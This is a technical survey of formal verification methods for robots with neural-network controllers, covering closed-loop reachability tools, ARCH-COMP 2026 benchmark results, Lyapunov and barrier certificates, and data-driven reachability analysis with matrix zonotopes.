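A Taylor model stores the state as a polynomial $p$ in the starting state and time, plus an interval $I$ that bounds the polynomial's error. For $\sin x$ with $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the polynomial $x - x^3/6$ is off by at most 0.00026, so $I$ can be $[-0.00026, 0.00026]$. The polynomial records how the present state depends on the starting state, but the errors in $I$ can never cancel. The polynomials also get long, since a cubic in 13 variables (twelve state variables and time) has up to 560 terms for each state variable.

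### Motion between two decisions

A robot keeps moving while its controller waits for the next reading. In most models that researchers verify, the network computes a control input about every 0.1 s, and the robot holds it constant until the next one. A differential equation describes the motion in between. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how a Taylor model can cover the whole interval between inputs.

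Suppose a robot coasts to a stop and its speed $x$ obeys $\dot x = -x$, with a starting speed $x_0$ of at most 1 m/s. The program starts with the constant $x_0$, puts it into the equation and integrates. Two rounds give the polynomial

$$p(\tau) = x_0\left(1 - \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\right).$$

The program then tries an error bound of 0.001 m/s for the first 0.1 s and puts the polynomial with this error through one more round. The resulting error is at most 0.00027 m/s. Because this is within the bound, the true speed provably stays within 0.001 m/s of the polynomial during that interval. If the resulting error were larger than the bound, the program would try a larger bound or a shorter interval.

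The result covers every moment from 0 to 0.1 s, so it leaves no gaps between time steps.

### What current programs can verify

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their programs at ARCH-COMP, a yearly event whose category for neural-network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four programs attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals and polytopes (shapes with flat faces).

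The networks in the event have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Programs that verify a network on its own have proved or disproved properties of image networks with 138 million parameters, but only for small changes to the input.

The table gives the time each program needed for a proof on some of the harder and easier tasks. It omits immrax, which analyses a different version of the closed loop.

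| Benchmark, 2026 | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Car-like robot | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
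| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |

Within 5 s, the quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m and hold it. Each component of its starting position and velocity can be anywhere from -0.4 to 0.4. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA proved this in 33 s, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six dimensions. However, CORA could not decide the double pendulum problem, which the other two tools proved.

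The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot drives around an obstacle to a goal in 6 s. The benchmark includes two networks of the same size, a standard controller trained on individual states and a robust one trained on small sets of states. CORA verified the standard controller in 412 s, after repeated splitting, and the robust one in 2.3 s. For this task, the change in training made more difference than the choice of program. The robust controller was easier to verify for every program that attempted both, but one pair of networks can't establish how general the effect is.

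No program solved the full docking task, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches another spacecraft. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states computed by CORA grew out of control before the end of the 40 s period. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the distance between the two spacecraft.

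In the CartPole task, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and makes a decision every 0.02 s. A 10 s run has 500 decisions, and each one can add error. CORA verified the controller only after reducing the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its specified size, so the proof covers about 2.6% of the original starting set.

These results come from the programs' own developers, who tuned the settings for each task. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the list of solved ones hardly changed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes.

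A small change to the model can reverse a verification result. immrax models the network as updating its output continuously instead of holding it between readings. Under that assumption, the single-pendulum controller fails its specification because the pendulum reaches the required range too late. The other three programs modelled a new decision every 0.05 s and proved that the same controller meets the specification. An engineer who models the controller's timing incorrectly could therefore obtain a valid proof that does not apply to the real robot.

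### Aircraft that follow every advisory and still collide

Closed-loop analysis can find failures that proofs about single decisions miss, as it did for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed these networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022) under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once and an intruder that flies straight. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backward from collisions to find which cells could lead to one. Where the proof failed, they used smaller cells, until they found starting states from which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision.

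The ten properties from the 2017 Reluplex study limit only individual advisories, so proving all of them would not have ruled out the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

ARCH-COMP includes a related system, VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend. Each second, one of nine small networks, selected according to the previous advisory, issues a new one. In the benchmark, an intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the aircraft, which is descending toward it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 ft at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot may choose any acceleration within a given range, so the programs tested two fixed strategies, always choosing the middle value or always choosing the worst one.

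| Initial descent | Pilot always accelerates by the middle value | Pilot always accelerates by the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | counterexample |
| 25.5 ft/s | counterexample | counterexample |
| 28.5 ft/s | counterexample | counterexample |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results. At 22.5 ft/s, whether the same networks are safe depends on how the pilot responds, which a proof about the networks alone could not show. The proofs also do not cover pilots who vary their acceleration from one second to the next.

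The failures at the two fastest descents provide little information about the networks. When the aircraft starts 129 ft above the intruder and is descending at 25.5 ft/s, even an immediate climb at the benchmark's strongest acceleration leaves a gap of 99.5 ft after two seconds, so no advisory could have met the requirement. These failures are also not collisions, because the two aircraft are still at least 15 s from losing their horizontal separation when the test ends.

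### Working backward from the unsafe set

One way to limit the build-up of error is to take fewer steps in the same direction. FABRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in 2026, computes reachable sets forward from the starting set for most of the period and backward from the unsafe set or the goal for the rest. The proof succeeds if, at the time where the two computations meet, the forward set does not overlap the backward set from the unsafe set, or lies entirely inside the backward set from the goal.

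The two halves of the specification need different backward sets:

- **To avoid the unsafe set,** the program computes an over-approximation of all states that might lead into it. The forward set must not overlap any of these states.
- **To reach the goal,** the program computes a set of states that all lead to the goal under every allowed disturbance. This set may be smaller than the true one but must not be larger, and the forward set has to fit inside it.

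Backward sets are hard to compute because many inputs to a network can give the same output. FABRIC starts with the robot's whole operating range and calculates which part of it could lead to the target. It then repeats the calculation within that part, where tighter bounds on the network and the dynamics shrink it further. The resulting sets were more than 40 times smaller in volume than those from an earlier program, HyBReach-MILP, for a car-like robot, and more than 2,900 times smaller for a rotating rigid body with six state variables.

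Adding backward analysis reduces total time in some cases and increases it in others. With the largest controller for the car-like robot, forward analysis alone took 2,928 s, while FABRIC took 794 s (385 s for the goal and 409 s for the unsafe set). For the rotating body with the smallest controller, FABRIC took about 12,400 s, compared with 6,980 s for forward analysis alone. On an easy task that forward analysis finished in 2 s, FABRIC took 17 s. Backward analysis saves time only where the forward calculation has become slow enough, and finding the best point for the two to meet still takes trial and error.

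### Branching over the whole loop

Network verifiers tighten loose bounds by splitting the problem, and a closed-loop verifier can do the same for the entire run. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, describes CLIPPER, a program that joins a copy of the network and the dynamics for every time step into one long calculation. It encloses the nonlinear dynamics between linear functions, as CROWN does with ReLU units. CLIPPER can then bound a late state directly in terms of the starting state, which keeps the dependence between them that a separate box at each step would lose.

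When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the starting set, a unit in the network, or the set of states at some intermediate step. In two tests with the same number of pieces, allowing intermediate splits reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only the starting set, but took up to a quarter more time.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from ARCH-COMP 2025, converted to discrete time. It produced results for ten, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. Four of the 12 specifications are false, and for these a "result" means only that the program computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications.

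On the car-like robot, CLIPPER took 79 s, while two older programs that encode the network and dynamics as mixed-integer problems took 3,941 and 16,348 s. CORA took 13 s, probably because CLIPPER outputs each set as a box, and boxes are subject to the wrapping effect when the robot turns. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on both navigation controllers.

None of the programs could verify the quadrotor in this comparison, although CORA verified it in 33 s at ARCH-COMP 2026. The conversion replaces the continuous motion during each step with a straight-line estimate, so the two results concern different dynamics models, and success in one setting does not imply success in the other.

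### Reachable sets fast enough for training and planning

An analysis that takes an hour is only practical for checking a finished controller, but Shen and Chou's program, DiffReach, is fast enough to use during training and planning. It restricts the polynomial in each Taylor model to a linear part and, optionally, a few quadratic terms. All sets then have the same fixed format, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once.

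DiffReach also uses the same format for the network and the motion. Some earlier programs convert a Taylor model to plain intervals before they analyse the network, which discards the dependence between variables, just as using separate intervals for $x$ and $u$ does. DiffReach instead passes the linear part of the Taylor model through the network.

In one test, Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for a simulated swarm of six linked quadrotors, which has 72 state variables. The computation took 0.20 s for 2 s of flight. The sets' position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling misses some extreme runs, so the true over-approximation is somewhat smaller than this ratio suggests.

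The ratio depends strongly on the robot. For a simulated arm with ten joints, the computed range of the arm's tip was 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the sampled one, and dividing the starting set into 512 pieces reduced this to about 1.5. Long periods are harder still. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, extending the period fivefold raised the typical volume ratio from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Dividing the starting set into eight pieces lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

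DiffReach is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change to a network's weights would change the size of the reachable set. Shen and Chou added that size to the quantity that training minimises. The resulting networks performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets, which agrees with the ARCH-COMP navigation result.

They also used the program to plan movements for a Kuka robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. For each candidate plan, the planner computes where the block could end up and penalises the plan if this reachable set is large or touches a forbidden area. It produced about ten new plans a second, or five with an extra refinement step. In simulation, the planner succeeded more often than ordinary planning when disturbances were large, but the test on the real arm was only a demonstration.

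The dynamics model in this experiment is itself a neural network trained on recorded pushes. The sets contain everything this network predicts for the allowed disturbances, but the guarantee does not cover the real block if it slides differently. Shen and Chou also say that contact between objects remains difficult, because motion changes abruptly when a robot touches something.

### Lyapunov functions

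All these methods prove safety only up to a fixed time $T$. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, argues that over-approximation limits $T$ in practice to seconds at most, which is too short to be meaningful for a flight of several hours. The longest period proved safe at ARCH-COMP 2026 is 40 s, for the spacecraft with the reduced range of starting speeds.

A certificate can remove the time limit. It is a function of the state that changes in a favourable direction at every step, so a proof about one step applies to all later ones. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function $V$, which acts as a measure of distance from a target state $x^*$. If $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ is the next state, the conditions are

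$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. $V$ then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step, and the robot approaches the target. For the line-following robot, $V(x) = x^2$ works. The next value is $0.25x^2$, so the last condition holds with $\kappa = 0.75$. The proof considers a single step, so the error has no chance to grow 58-fold.

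The conditions must hold in a region that the robot never leaves, and this complicates the check. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, but a robot near the corner of a box may leave it even while $V$ shrinks. Li and colleagues therefore use only the part of a box $B$ where $V$ is below some level $\rho$. The verifier has to prove, for every $x$ in the box,

$$\big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in B\big) \quad \text{or} \quad V(x) \ge \rho.$$

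If a state has $V(x) < \rho$, the second alternative is false, so the first must be true. The next state is then inside the box and still has $V < \rho$, so the same argument applies to every later step.

The verifier combines the controller, the dynamics and $V$, which may also be a network, into one formula and checks it by branch and bound. For continuous motion, the check also requires the slope of $V$, so the verifier adds the steps that compute it to the formula.

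The proof gets difficult close to the target, where $V$ and its change both approach zero and even slightly loose bounds are inconclusive. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and prove instead that the robot enters this region in finite time and stays there, which is enough for most practical purposes.

Disturbances weaken the claim in a similar way. If a disturbance can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ in one step, the next value is at most $(1-\kappa)\rho + \nu$. This bound is at most $\rho$ when $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. The robot then remains in the region but may never settle at the target.

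### Barrier functions

Many robots have no single target state and only need to stay out of danger. A barrier function $h$ is zero or positive at the states that the engineer wants the robot to stay in, and negative outside them. For continuous motion, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \ge -\alpha\, h(x) \quad \text{whenever } h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $f$ now gives the rate at which the state changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when the robot is far from danger but not at all when $h = 0$, so $h$ never becomes negative.

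For a robot that drives toward a wall and can change its speed instantly, $h$ can be the distance $d$ to the wall. The condition then limits the speed to $\alpha d$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.5 m/s when 1 m away and up to 0.1 m/s when 0.2 m away. A robot that needs room to brake requires a different function, such as $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking deceleration. This $h$ is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, and full braking keeps it constant.

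A verifier checks the barrier condition over a box as it would a Lyapunov condition, but skips states where $h$ is negative. Engineers can also use barrier functions as filters while the robot runs, which requires checking the condition only at the current state.

The hard part is finding a suitable function. Researchers often train $V$ or $h$ as a second network alongside the controller. When the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, they add it to the training data and try again. This loop may never produce a proof, but that does not show the robot is unsafe, because a different function might have worked. The box also has one dimension per state variable, so cutting each side into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and $10^{12}$ for twelve.

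### Separating the network from the long-term proof

Mitsch outlines another way to prove claims without a time limit, which makes proofs about single decisions useful again. An engineer first writes a control envelope, which lists situations and the control inputs allowed in each. For a braking robot, the envelope might allow any acceleration while there is enough room to stop and require full braking otherwise. The engineer then uses a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to prove that any controller staying within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. This proof uses the equations of motion but not the network's weights.

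A network verifier then only has to prove that the network's output lies within the envelope for every input. Existing programs can check this input-output property for much larger networks than they can handle in a closed loop. Real envelopes often contain nonlinear limits such as $v^2/(2b)$, so the verifier needs an extra step to deal with them.

Mitsch sketches the full framework and lists open problems, including how to extract an envelope from an already trained network. The theorem still depends on the dynamics model, as every closed-loop proof does, but it extends a guarantee about single decisions to the whole trajectory, which the ten ACAS Xu properties do not.

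## Reachable sets computed from recorded motion data

Closed-loop proofs start from a dynamics model that the engineer has written down. For many robots, nobody has a model good enough to support a safety claim. Friction depends on the floor, tyres wear, a load changes how the robot accelerates, and a manufacturer may not publish how its motor controller responds to commands. Recordings of the robot's motion are often much easier to get. Many slightly different models could have produced the same recordings, however, so an engineer who fits a single model to them cannot assume it is true.

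Data-driven reachability analysis uses every model consistent with the recorded motion data, given an assumed bound on the disturbance. It then computes how the set of starting states evolves under all of these models at once.

### One unknown number

Suppose a coasting robot's speed $x$, in m/s, changes from one step to the next according to

$$x' = ax + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1,$$

where $a$ is unknown. In one recording the speed falls from 1 to 0.85. The disturbance was at most 0.1 in either direction, so $a$ lies between 0.75 and 0.95. In a second recording the speed falls from 2 to 1.55, so $2a$ lies between 1.45 and 1.65, and $a$ between 0.725 and 0.825. Only values from 0.75 to 0.825 explain both recordings.

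If the robot's speed is now between 0.9 and 1.1, the lowest possible next speed is $0.75 \times 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.575$ and the highest is $0.825 \times 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.0075$. The interval $[0.575, 1.0075]$ is guaranteed to contain the next speed, even though $a$ is unknown.

The second recording gave an interval half as wide as the first because the robot was moving twice as fast, which made the effect of $a$ larger relative to the same disturbance. Further recordings can only narrow the interval or leave it unchanged.

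### When the noise limit is wrong

The guarantee depends on the disturbance staying within the limit of 0.1. Suppose the disturbance can reach 0.2 and the true value of $a$ is 0.7. A disturbance of 0.15 in each recording then produces the same data, $0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85$ and $1.4 + 0.15 = 1.55$, so the program excludes the true model. From a speed of 0.9, the robot could slow to $0.63 - 0.2 = 0.43$, which is below the computed minimum of 0.575.

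These two recordings do not reveal the mistake, but a third might. If it showed the speed falling from 1 to 0.6, the limit of 0.1 would put $a$ between 0.5 and 0.7, which does not overlap with the earlier interval, so the set of models would be empty. An empty set proves that the limit or the form of the equation is wrong, but a non-empty set does not prove that they are right.

A larger limit is safer but makes the result less useful. With a limit of 0.2, $a$ lies between 0.675 and 0.875, and the next speed lies between 0.41 and 1.16. That interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one for a limit of 0.1.

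Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, start with a deliberately broad description of the disturbance and use the data to tighten it. The recordings partly reveal the past disturbances. In the example with a limit of 0.1, the first disturbance must have been between 0.025 and 0.1, because no other value fits both recordings. Narrowing the range of past disturbances shrinks the set of models. For future disturbances, they search for the smallest shifted and scaled copy of the original description that still covers the values inferred for the past ones.

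Their description includes a Gaussian part, which has no hard limit, so the final guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. Covering more recordings with the same probability requires wider bounds. A single Gaussian number needs a bound of 1.96 standard deviations for 95% probability. Sixty recorded steps of a robot with five state variables contain 300 such numbers, and covering them all together with the same probability takes about 3.8 standard deviations for each. The original description must also be wide enough, or the method can exclude the true model, as the fixed limit of 0.1 did.

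### Matrix zonotopes

A robot with several state variables needs matrices instead of the single number $a$. If its motion is linear, then

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

with $A$ and $B$ unknown. The program puts the recorded states and inputs into the columns of a matrix $D$ and the states that followed them into the columns of $X_+$. If $N$ is the unknown matrix of disturbances during the recordings, all the recordings together satisfy

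$$X_+ = [A\ \ B]\,D + N.$$

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) introduced a way to solve this equation for all possible $N$ at once, which Alanwar and colleagues later extended. A matrix zonotope is a zonotope whose centre and direction vectors are matrices. The disturbance limit gives a matrix zonotope $\mathcal N$ that contains every possible $N$. The program then chooses a matrix $H$ with $DH = I$, usually the pseudoinverse of $D$, and computes

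$$\mathcal M = (X_+ - \mathcal N)\,H.$$

The proof that $\mathcal M$ contains the true model takes one line. The true $N$ is in $\mathcal N$, and $(X_+ - N)H = [A\ \ B]\,DH = [A\ \ B]$. The program can now compute reachable sets by repeating

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \mathcal M\,(\hat R_t \times U_t) + W,$$

where $U_t$ is the set of possible inputs. The theorem of Alanwar and colleagues guarantees that every $\hat R_t$ contains the true reachable set.

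The theorem requires the rows of $D$ to be linearly independent, because otherwise no suitable $H$ exists. The number of recorded steps must therefore be at least the number of state variables plus the number of inputs. If the input equaled the state in every recording of a system $x' = ax + bu + w$, the data would reveal only the sum $a + b$. The models $a = 0.8,\ b = 0$ and $a = 0.5,\ b = 0.3$ would fit equally well but predict different motion for any other input. An engineer can check linear independence directly from the recordings, but cannot check the noise limit that way.

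In the one-number example, the pseudoinverse weights the two recordings by 0.2 and 0.4 and gives values of $a$ from 0.73 to 0.85. The exact interval is $[0.75, 0.825]$. The pseudoinverse gives a wider interval because it lets the two disturbances vary independently, including combinations in which the first recording implies $a = 0.95$ and the second implies $a = 0.825$. A constrained matrix zonotope also requires one model to fit all recordings, which recovers the exact interval in this example.

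The extra constraints slow the computation. Alanwar and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated system with five state variables, one input and 30 recorded steps. The plain version took about 8 ms on a laptop and the constrained version took 12.5 s. When they also specified which state variables do not influence each other, the sets shrank further and the computation took 19.5 s.

Sensor errors are harder to handle than disturbances. If each measurement of $x$ is off by some $v$, the error in the equation becomes $w + v' - av$, which depends on the unknown $a$. The proof by Alanwar and colleagues assumes the engineer can bound this combined error anyway, and in their simulation they calculated the bound from the true matrix. They also offer a practical method that needs only a bound on $v$. It produced the smallest sets in their test, but its guarantee holds only if the recordings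 happen to include the most extreme errors.

### Choosing better recordings

The width of the model set depends on what the robot did during recording and on the choice of $H$. Xie, Raimondo and colleagues (2026) improve both in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design*.

Many matrices satisfy $DH = I$, and all of them give a sound result. Xie and colleagues choose the one whose rows have the smallest total length, because each row determines how much of one recording's disturbance enters the model set. In the one-number example, this choice uses only the faster recording and gives $[0.725, 0.825]$, which is narrower than the pseudoinverse's $[0.73, 0.85]$. Both intervals contain the true $a$, so a program could also intersect them to get $[0.73, 0.825]$, which is narrower than either.

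To get more informative recordings, the program picks each input while the robot is moving. It needs no model, and favours inputs that push the state and input in directions that earlier recordings cover least.

Xie and colleagues tested these changes on a simulated linear system with five state variables, three inputs and 60 recorded steps. They compared the volume of the reachable set after six steps with the volume computed from the true model.

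| Recordings and choice of $H$ | Volume relative to the true model's set | Average width per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, pseudoinverse | 64 times | 2.3 times |
| Designed inputs, pseudoinverse | 42 times | 2.1 times |
| Designed inputs, short rows | 17 times | 1.8 times |

The last column, the fifth root of the volume ratio, suggests that a typical side of the best set is still nearly twice as long as it needs to be, which could matter in a narrow corridor. Designing inputs also means sending the robot varied and sometimes large commands before anyone has proved them safe, so the recordings need to be made in an open space.

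The same work covers systems that switch between linear modes, such as a wheel that either grips or slips. The program builds a separate model set for each mode and splits the reachable set wherever it crosses the boundary between modes. The engineer has to know where that boundary is. With two modes, the number of pieces can double at every step, up to 1,024 after ten steps, although the program discards empty pieces. The test system had only two state variables.

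### Products of sets and nonconvex shapes

Every step multiplies a set of models by a set of states, and zonotopes cannot represent the result exactly. Suppose $a = 0.79 + 0.06\beta$ and $x = 1 + 0.1\alpha$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −1 and 1. The product contains the term $0.006\,\alpha\beta$. A zonotope has to replace $\alpha\beta$ with a new independent factor, which lowers the computed minimum of $ax$ from its true value of 0.657 to 0.645. A small difference of this kind recurs at every step.

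Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, store the product $\alpha\beta$ itself, as a polynomial zonotope does, together with any constraints on the factors, so the multiplication is exact. Their format can also describe nonconvex sets. If a robot may be to the left or right of a pillar, a convex set that contains both possibilities also contains the pillar, so the check would report a collision that cannot happen.

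Zhang and colleagues also intersect the model set from each new batch of recordings with the previous model set, so the set never grows. They report that their reachable sets were much smaller than those from earlier methods in simulated linear and polynomial examples. "Exact" refers only to these set operations, so a noise limit set too high still makes the result too large.

Exact products also increase the number of vectors needed to store each set. In the test by Xie and colleagues, the model set has 300 direction matrices and the first set of states and inputs has eight direction vectors. Multiplying the two sets gives 2,708 vectors after one step. Programs therefore merge vectors after each step, which brings back some over-approximation.

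### Nonlinear motion

A wheeled robot's motion is nonlinear because the direction it moves in depends on its heading. Using the linear method anyway can break the guarantee that the computed sets contain the true ones, as happened when Alanwar and colleagues applied it to a simulated chemical reactor with nonlinear dynamics.

The linear method still works with small changes if the engineer knows that the equations are polynomials of limited degree. The program treats terms such as $x^2$ and $xu$ as additional entries in $D$, and the unknown coefficients still enter linearly. For other nonlinear systems, Alanwar and colleagues give an algorithm that fits a new linear model at each step and adds margins for its errors.

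A robot coasting against air resistance illustrates the steps. If its speed is $x$, its speed one time step later is $f(x) = x - 0.1x^2$. The program does not have this formula, but it has five noise-free recordings, taken at speeds of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The robot's present speed is between 0.9 and 1.1.

1. **Compute a margin for the gaps.** Before the first step, the program calculates how much the motion could differ between recordings. This takes two numbers. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast $f$ can change, so that $\|f(z) - f(z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|$ for any two combinations $z$ and $z'$ of state and input. The covering radius $\delta$ is the largest distance from any reachable combination to the nearest recording. Here $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.25$.
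2. **Fit a local model.** The program shifts the data so that the centre of the current set becomes the origin, then fits a constant and a slope by least squares. The result is $0.85 + 0.8(x - 1)$.
3. **Bound the errors at the recordings.** It finds the largest positive and negative errors of the fitted model over all recordings, separately for each state variable. It also widens this range by the noise limit, because each recorded error includes a disturbance. In the example, no error exceeds 0.05.
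4. **Compute the next set.** It applies the fitted model to the current set and adds the disturbance, the error range from step 3 and the margin from step 1. The model alone gives $[0.77, 0.93]$, and the error range widens this to $[0.72, 0.98]$. The true range is $[0.819, 0.979]$. The margin for the gaps comes on top.

The program then returns to step 2 with the new set and a new centre.

The published algorithm makes the margin in step 1 too small. It adds $L\delta/2$ in each direction, but its proof allows the motion to differ by up to $L\delta$ from the nearest recording. Suppose recordings at 0, 1 and 2 all lead to a next state of 0, but between 0 and 1 the next state rises with slope 1 to almost 0.5 and falls again. With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the algorithm computes the set $[-0.25, 0.25]$ for a robot that starts at 0.5. The robot's true next state is almost 0.5, which is outside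 the set.

A second flaw in the proof is that it evaluates the fitted model at the nearest recording, while the algorithm evaluates it at the robot's own state. A margin of $(L + m)\,\delta$, where $m$ is the steepest slope of the fitted model, corrects both flaws. In the air-resistance example, the published margin is 0.125 and the corrected one is 0.45. The corrected set is $[0.27, 1.43]$, about seven times as wide as the true range, and nearly all of the excess comes from the gaps between recordings. Recording every 0.05 instead of every 0.5 would reduce the corrected margin to 0.045.

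### Can an engineer know the Lipschitz constant?

Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ and $\delta$ are hard to determine in practice. They suggest estimating $L$ as the steepest slope between any two recordings, if the data are evenly spread. Without noise, this estimate can never exceed the true constant, so any error makes the safety margin too small. In the example where three recordings all lead to 0, both the estimate and the margin are zero. Noise can raise or lower the estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate a guaranteed upper bound.

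A safer source for $L$ is a physical limit, such as the motor's greatest acceleration or the robot's tightest turn, which restricts how sharply the next state can depend on the present one. Such a limit is a small part of a dynamics model, but it is much simpler than the full equations. For a robot that collides with objects, a finite $L$ may not exist, because an arbitrarily small change in position can decide whether the robot hits an edge or passes it.

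### Are the recordings dense enough?

The suggested estimate of $\delta$ is the largest distance from any recording to its nearest neighbour. It is computed only at the recorded points, so it can miss large gaps between them. Four recordings at 0, 0.01, 2 and 2.01 give an estimate of 0.01, although a robot at 1 would be 0.99 from the nearest one. The estimate can be too small even when the recordings form a perfect grid. In six dimensions, the distance from the centre of a grid cell to the nearest recording is 1.22 times the grid spacing.

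The number of recordings needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this algorithm to check motion commands from a language model, based on 600 recorded steps. It describes the robot by six numbers: two for position, the cosine and sine of the heading, the speed and the turning rate. An ideal six-dimensional grid of 600 recordings would have only 2.9 points along each axis.

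Known symmetries reduce the number of recordings needed. Hafez and colleagues assume that the robot moves the same way everywhere, so recordings need not cover every position. The cosine and sine describe a single angle, the heading, which leaves three dimensions (heading, speed and turning rate). In these, 600 recordings provide 8.4 points per axis, a density that would take 360,000 recordings in all six dimensions. If the floor is level and uniform and the program measures motion relative to the robot, the heading may not matter either, and 600 recordings then provide about 24 points per axis. A sloping floor would make the motion depend on heading, and a patch of carpet would make it depend on position.

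These figures are optimistic because data recorded from a real robot doesn't form a grid. The robot spends most of its time at ordinary speeds and in gentle turns, so the data has the largest gaps for the sudden manoeuvres that matter in an emergency.

There is also a circularity, because $L$ and $\delta$ must hold throughout the reachable set, which the program has not yet computed. An engineer can resolve it by first choosing a region in which both numbers hold. The guarantee then lasts until a computed set or its inputs leave that region, because the assumptions are valid at every step before then.

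### Updating the model while the robot runs

Old recordings can become misleading when the robot changes. Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025), in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, update the model set with every new measurement. Their method compares the measurement with the prediction, shifts the centre of the model set to reduce the error, and shrinks the set in the directions the measurement is informative about. It then enlarges the set slightly because the robot may have changed since the last step.

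A forgetting factor $\lambda$ controls this enlargement. With $\lambda = 0.92$, the program multiplies the direction matrices by 1.043 at each update. The proof therefore requires that the robot change at each step by no more than about 4.3% of the remaining uncertainty. A smaller $\lambda$ allows faster change but produces larger reachable sets.

Naderi and colleagues compared this method with the fixed-data method of Alanwar and colleagues in three tests:

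- **A linear system that drifts.** This simulated system has five state variables, and its coefficients change by up to 0.0003 per step. The fixed-data method's sets failed to contain the true reachable sets, while the updated ones contained them.
- **A chemical reactor.** The updated method used only the five newest recordings to bound the errors of its linear model and predicted four steps ahead. Its sets were smaller than those the fixed-data method computed from 35 recorded runs, because it only had to cover the nonlinearity near the current state.
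- **A small car carrying a load.** The researchers put a 2 kg payload on a JetRacer, a small robot car, and predicted three steps ahead. The fixed-data method again failed to contain the car's motion, while the updated method succeeded.

The car test shows how a change in the robot can invalidate a guarantee based on old data, but it is weaker evidence for the new guarantee. The car has three state variables and two inputs, and five recordings cannot cover a five-dimensional space densely. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold while data are sparse, and their algorithm, like that of Hafez and colleagues, uses the margin of $L\delta/2$. The updated sets contained the car's motion in this experiment, but the theorem does not ensure that they would on the next drive.

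### The largest systems tried

| System | State variables | Inputs | Recorded steps used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, simulated | 5 | 3 | 60 | Xie and colleagues |
| Linear with drift, simulated | 5 | 1 | 30 | Naderi and colleagues |
| Polynomial, simulated | 2 | 2 | 140 | Alanwar and colleagues |
| Reactor, simulated | 2 | 2 | newest 5 for the error bound | Naderi and colleagues |
| JetRacer car, real | 3 | 2 | newest 5 for the error bound | Naderi and colleagues |

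Alanwar and colleagues also tested their nonlinear algorithm on a small physical car, using recordings from earlier drives. The computed sets contained the car's path, but each prediction covered only one step.

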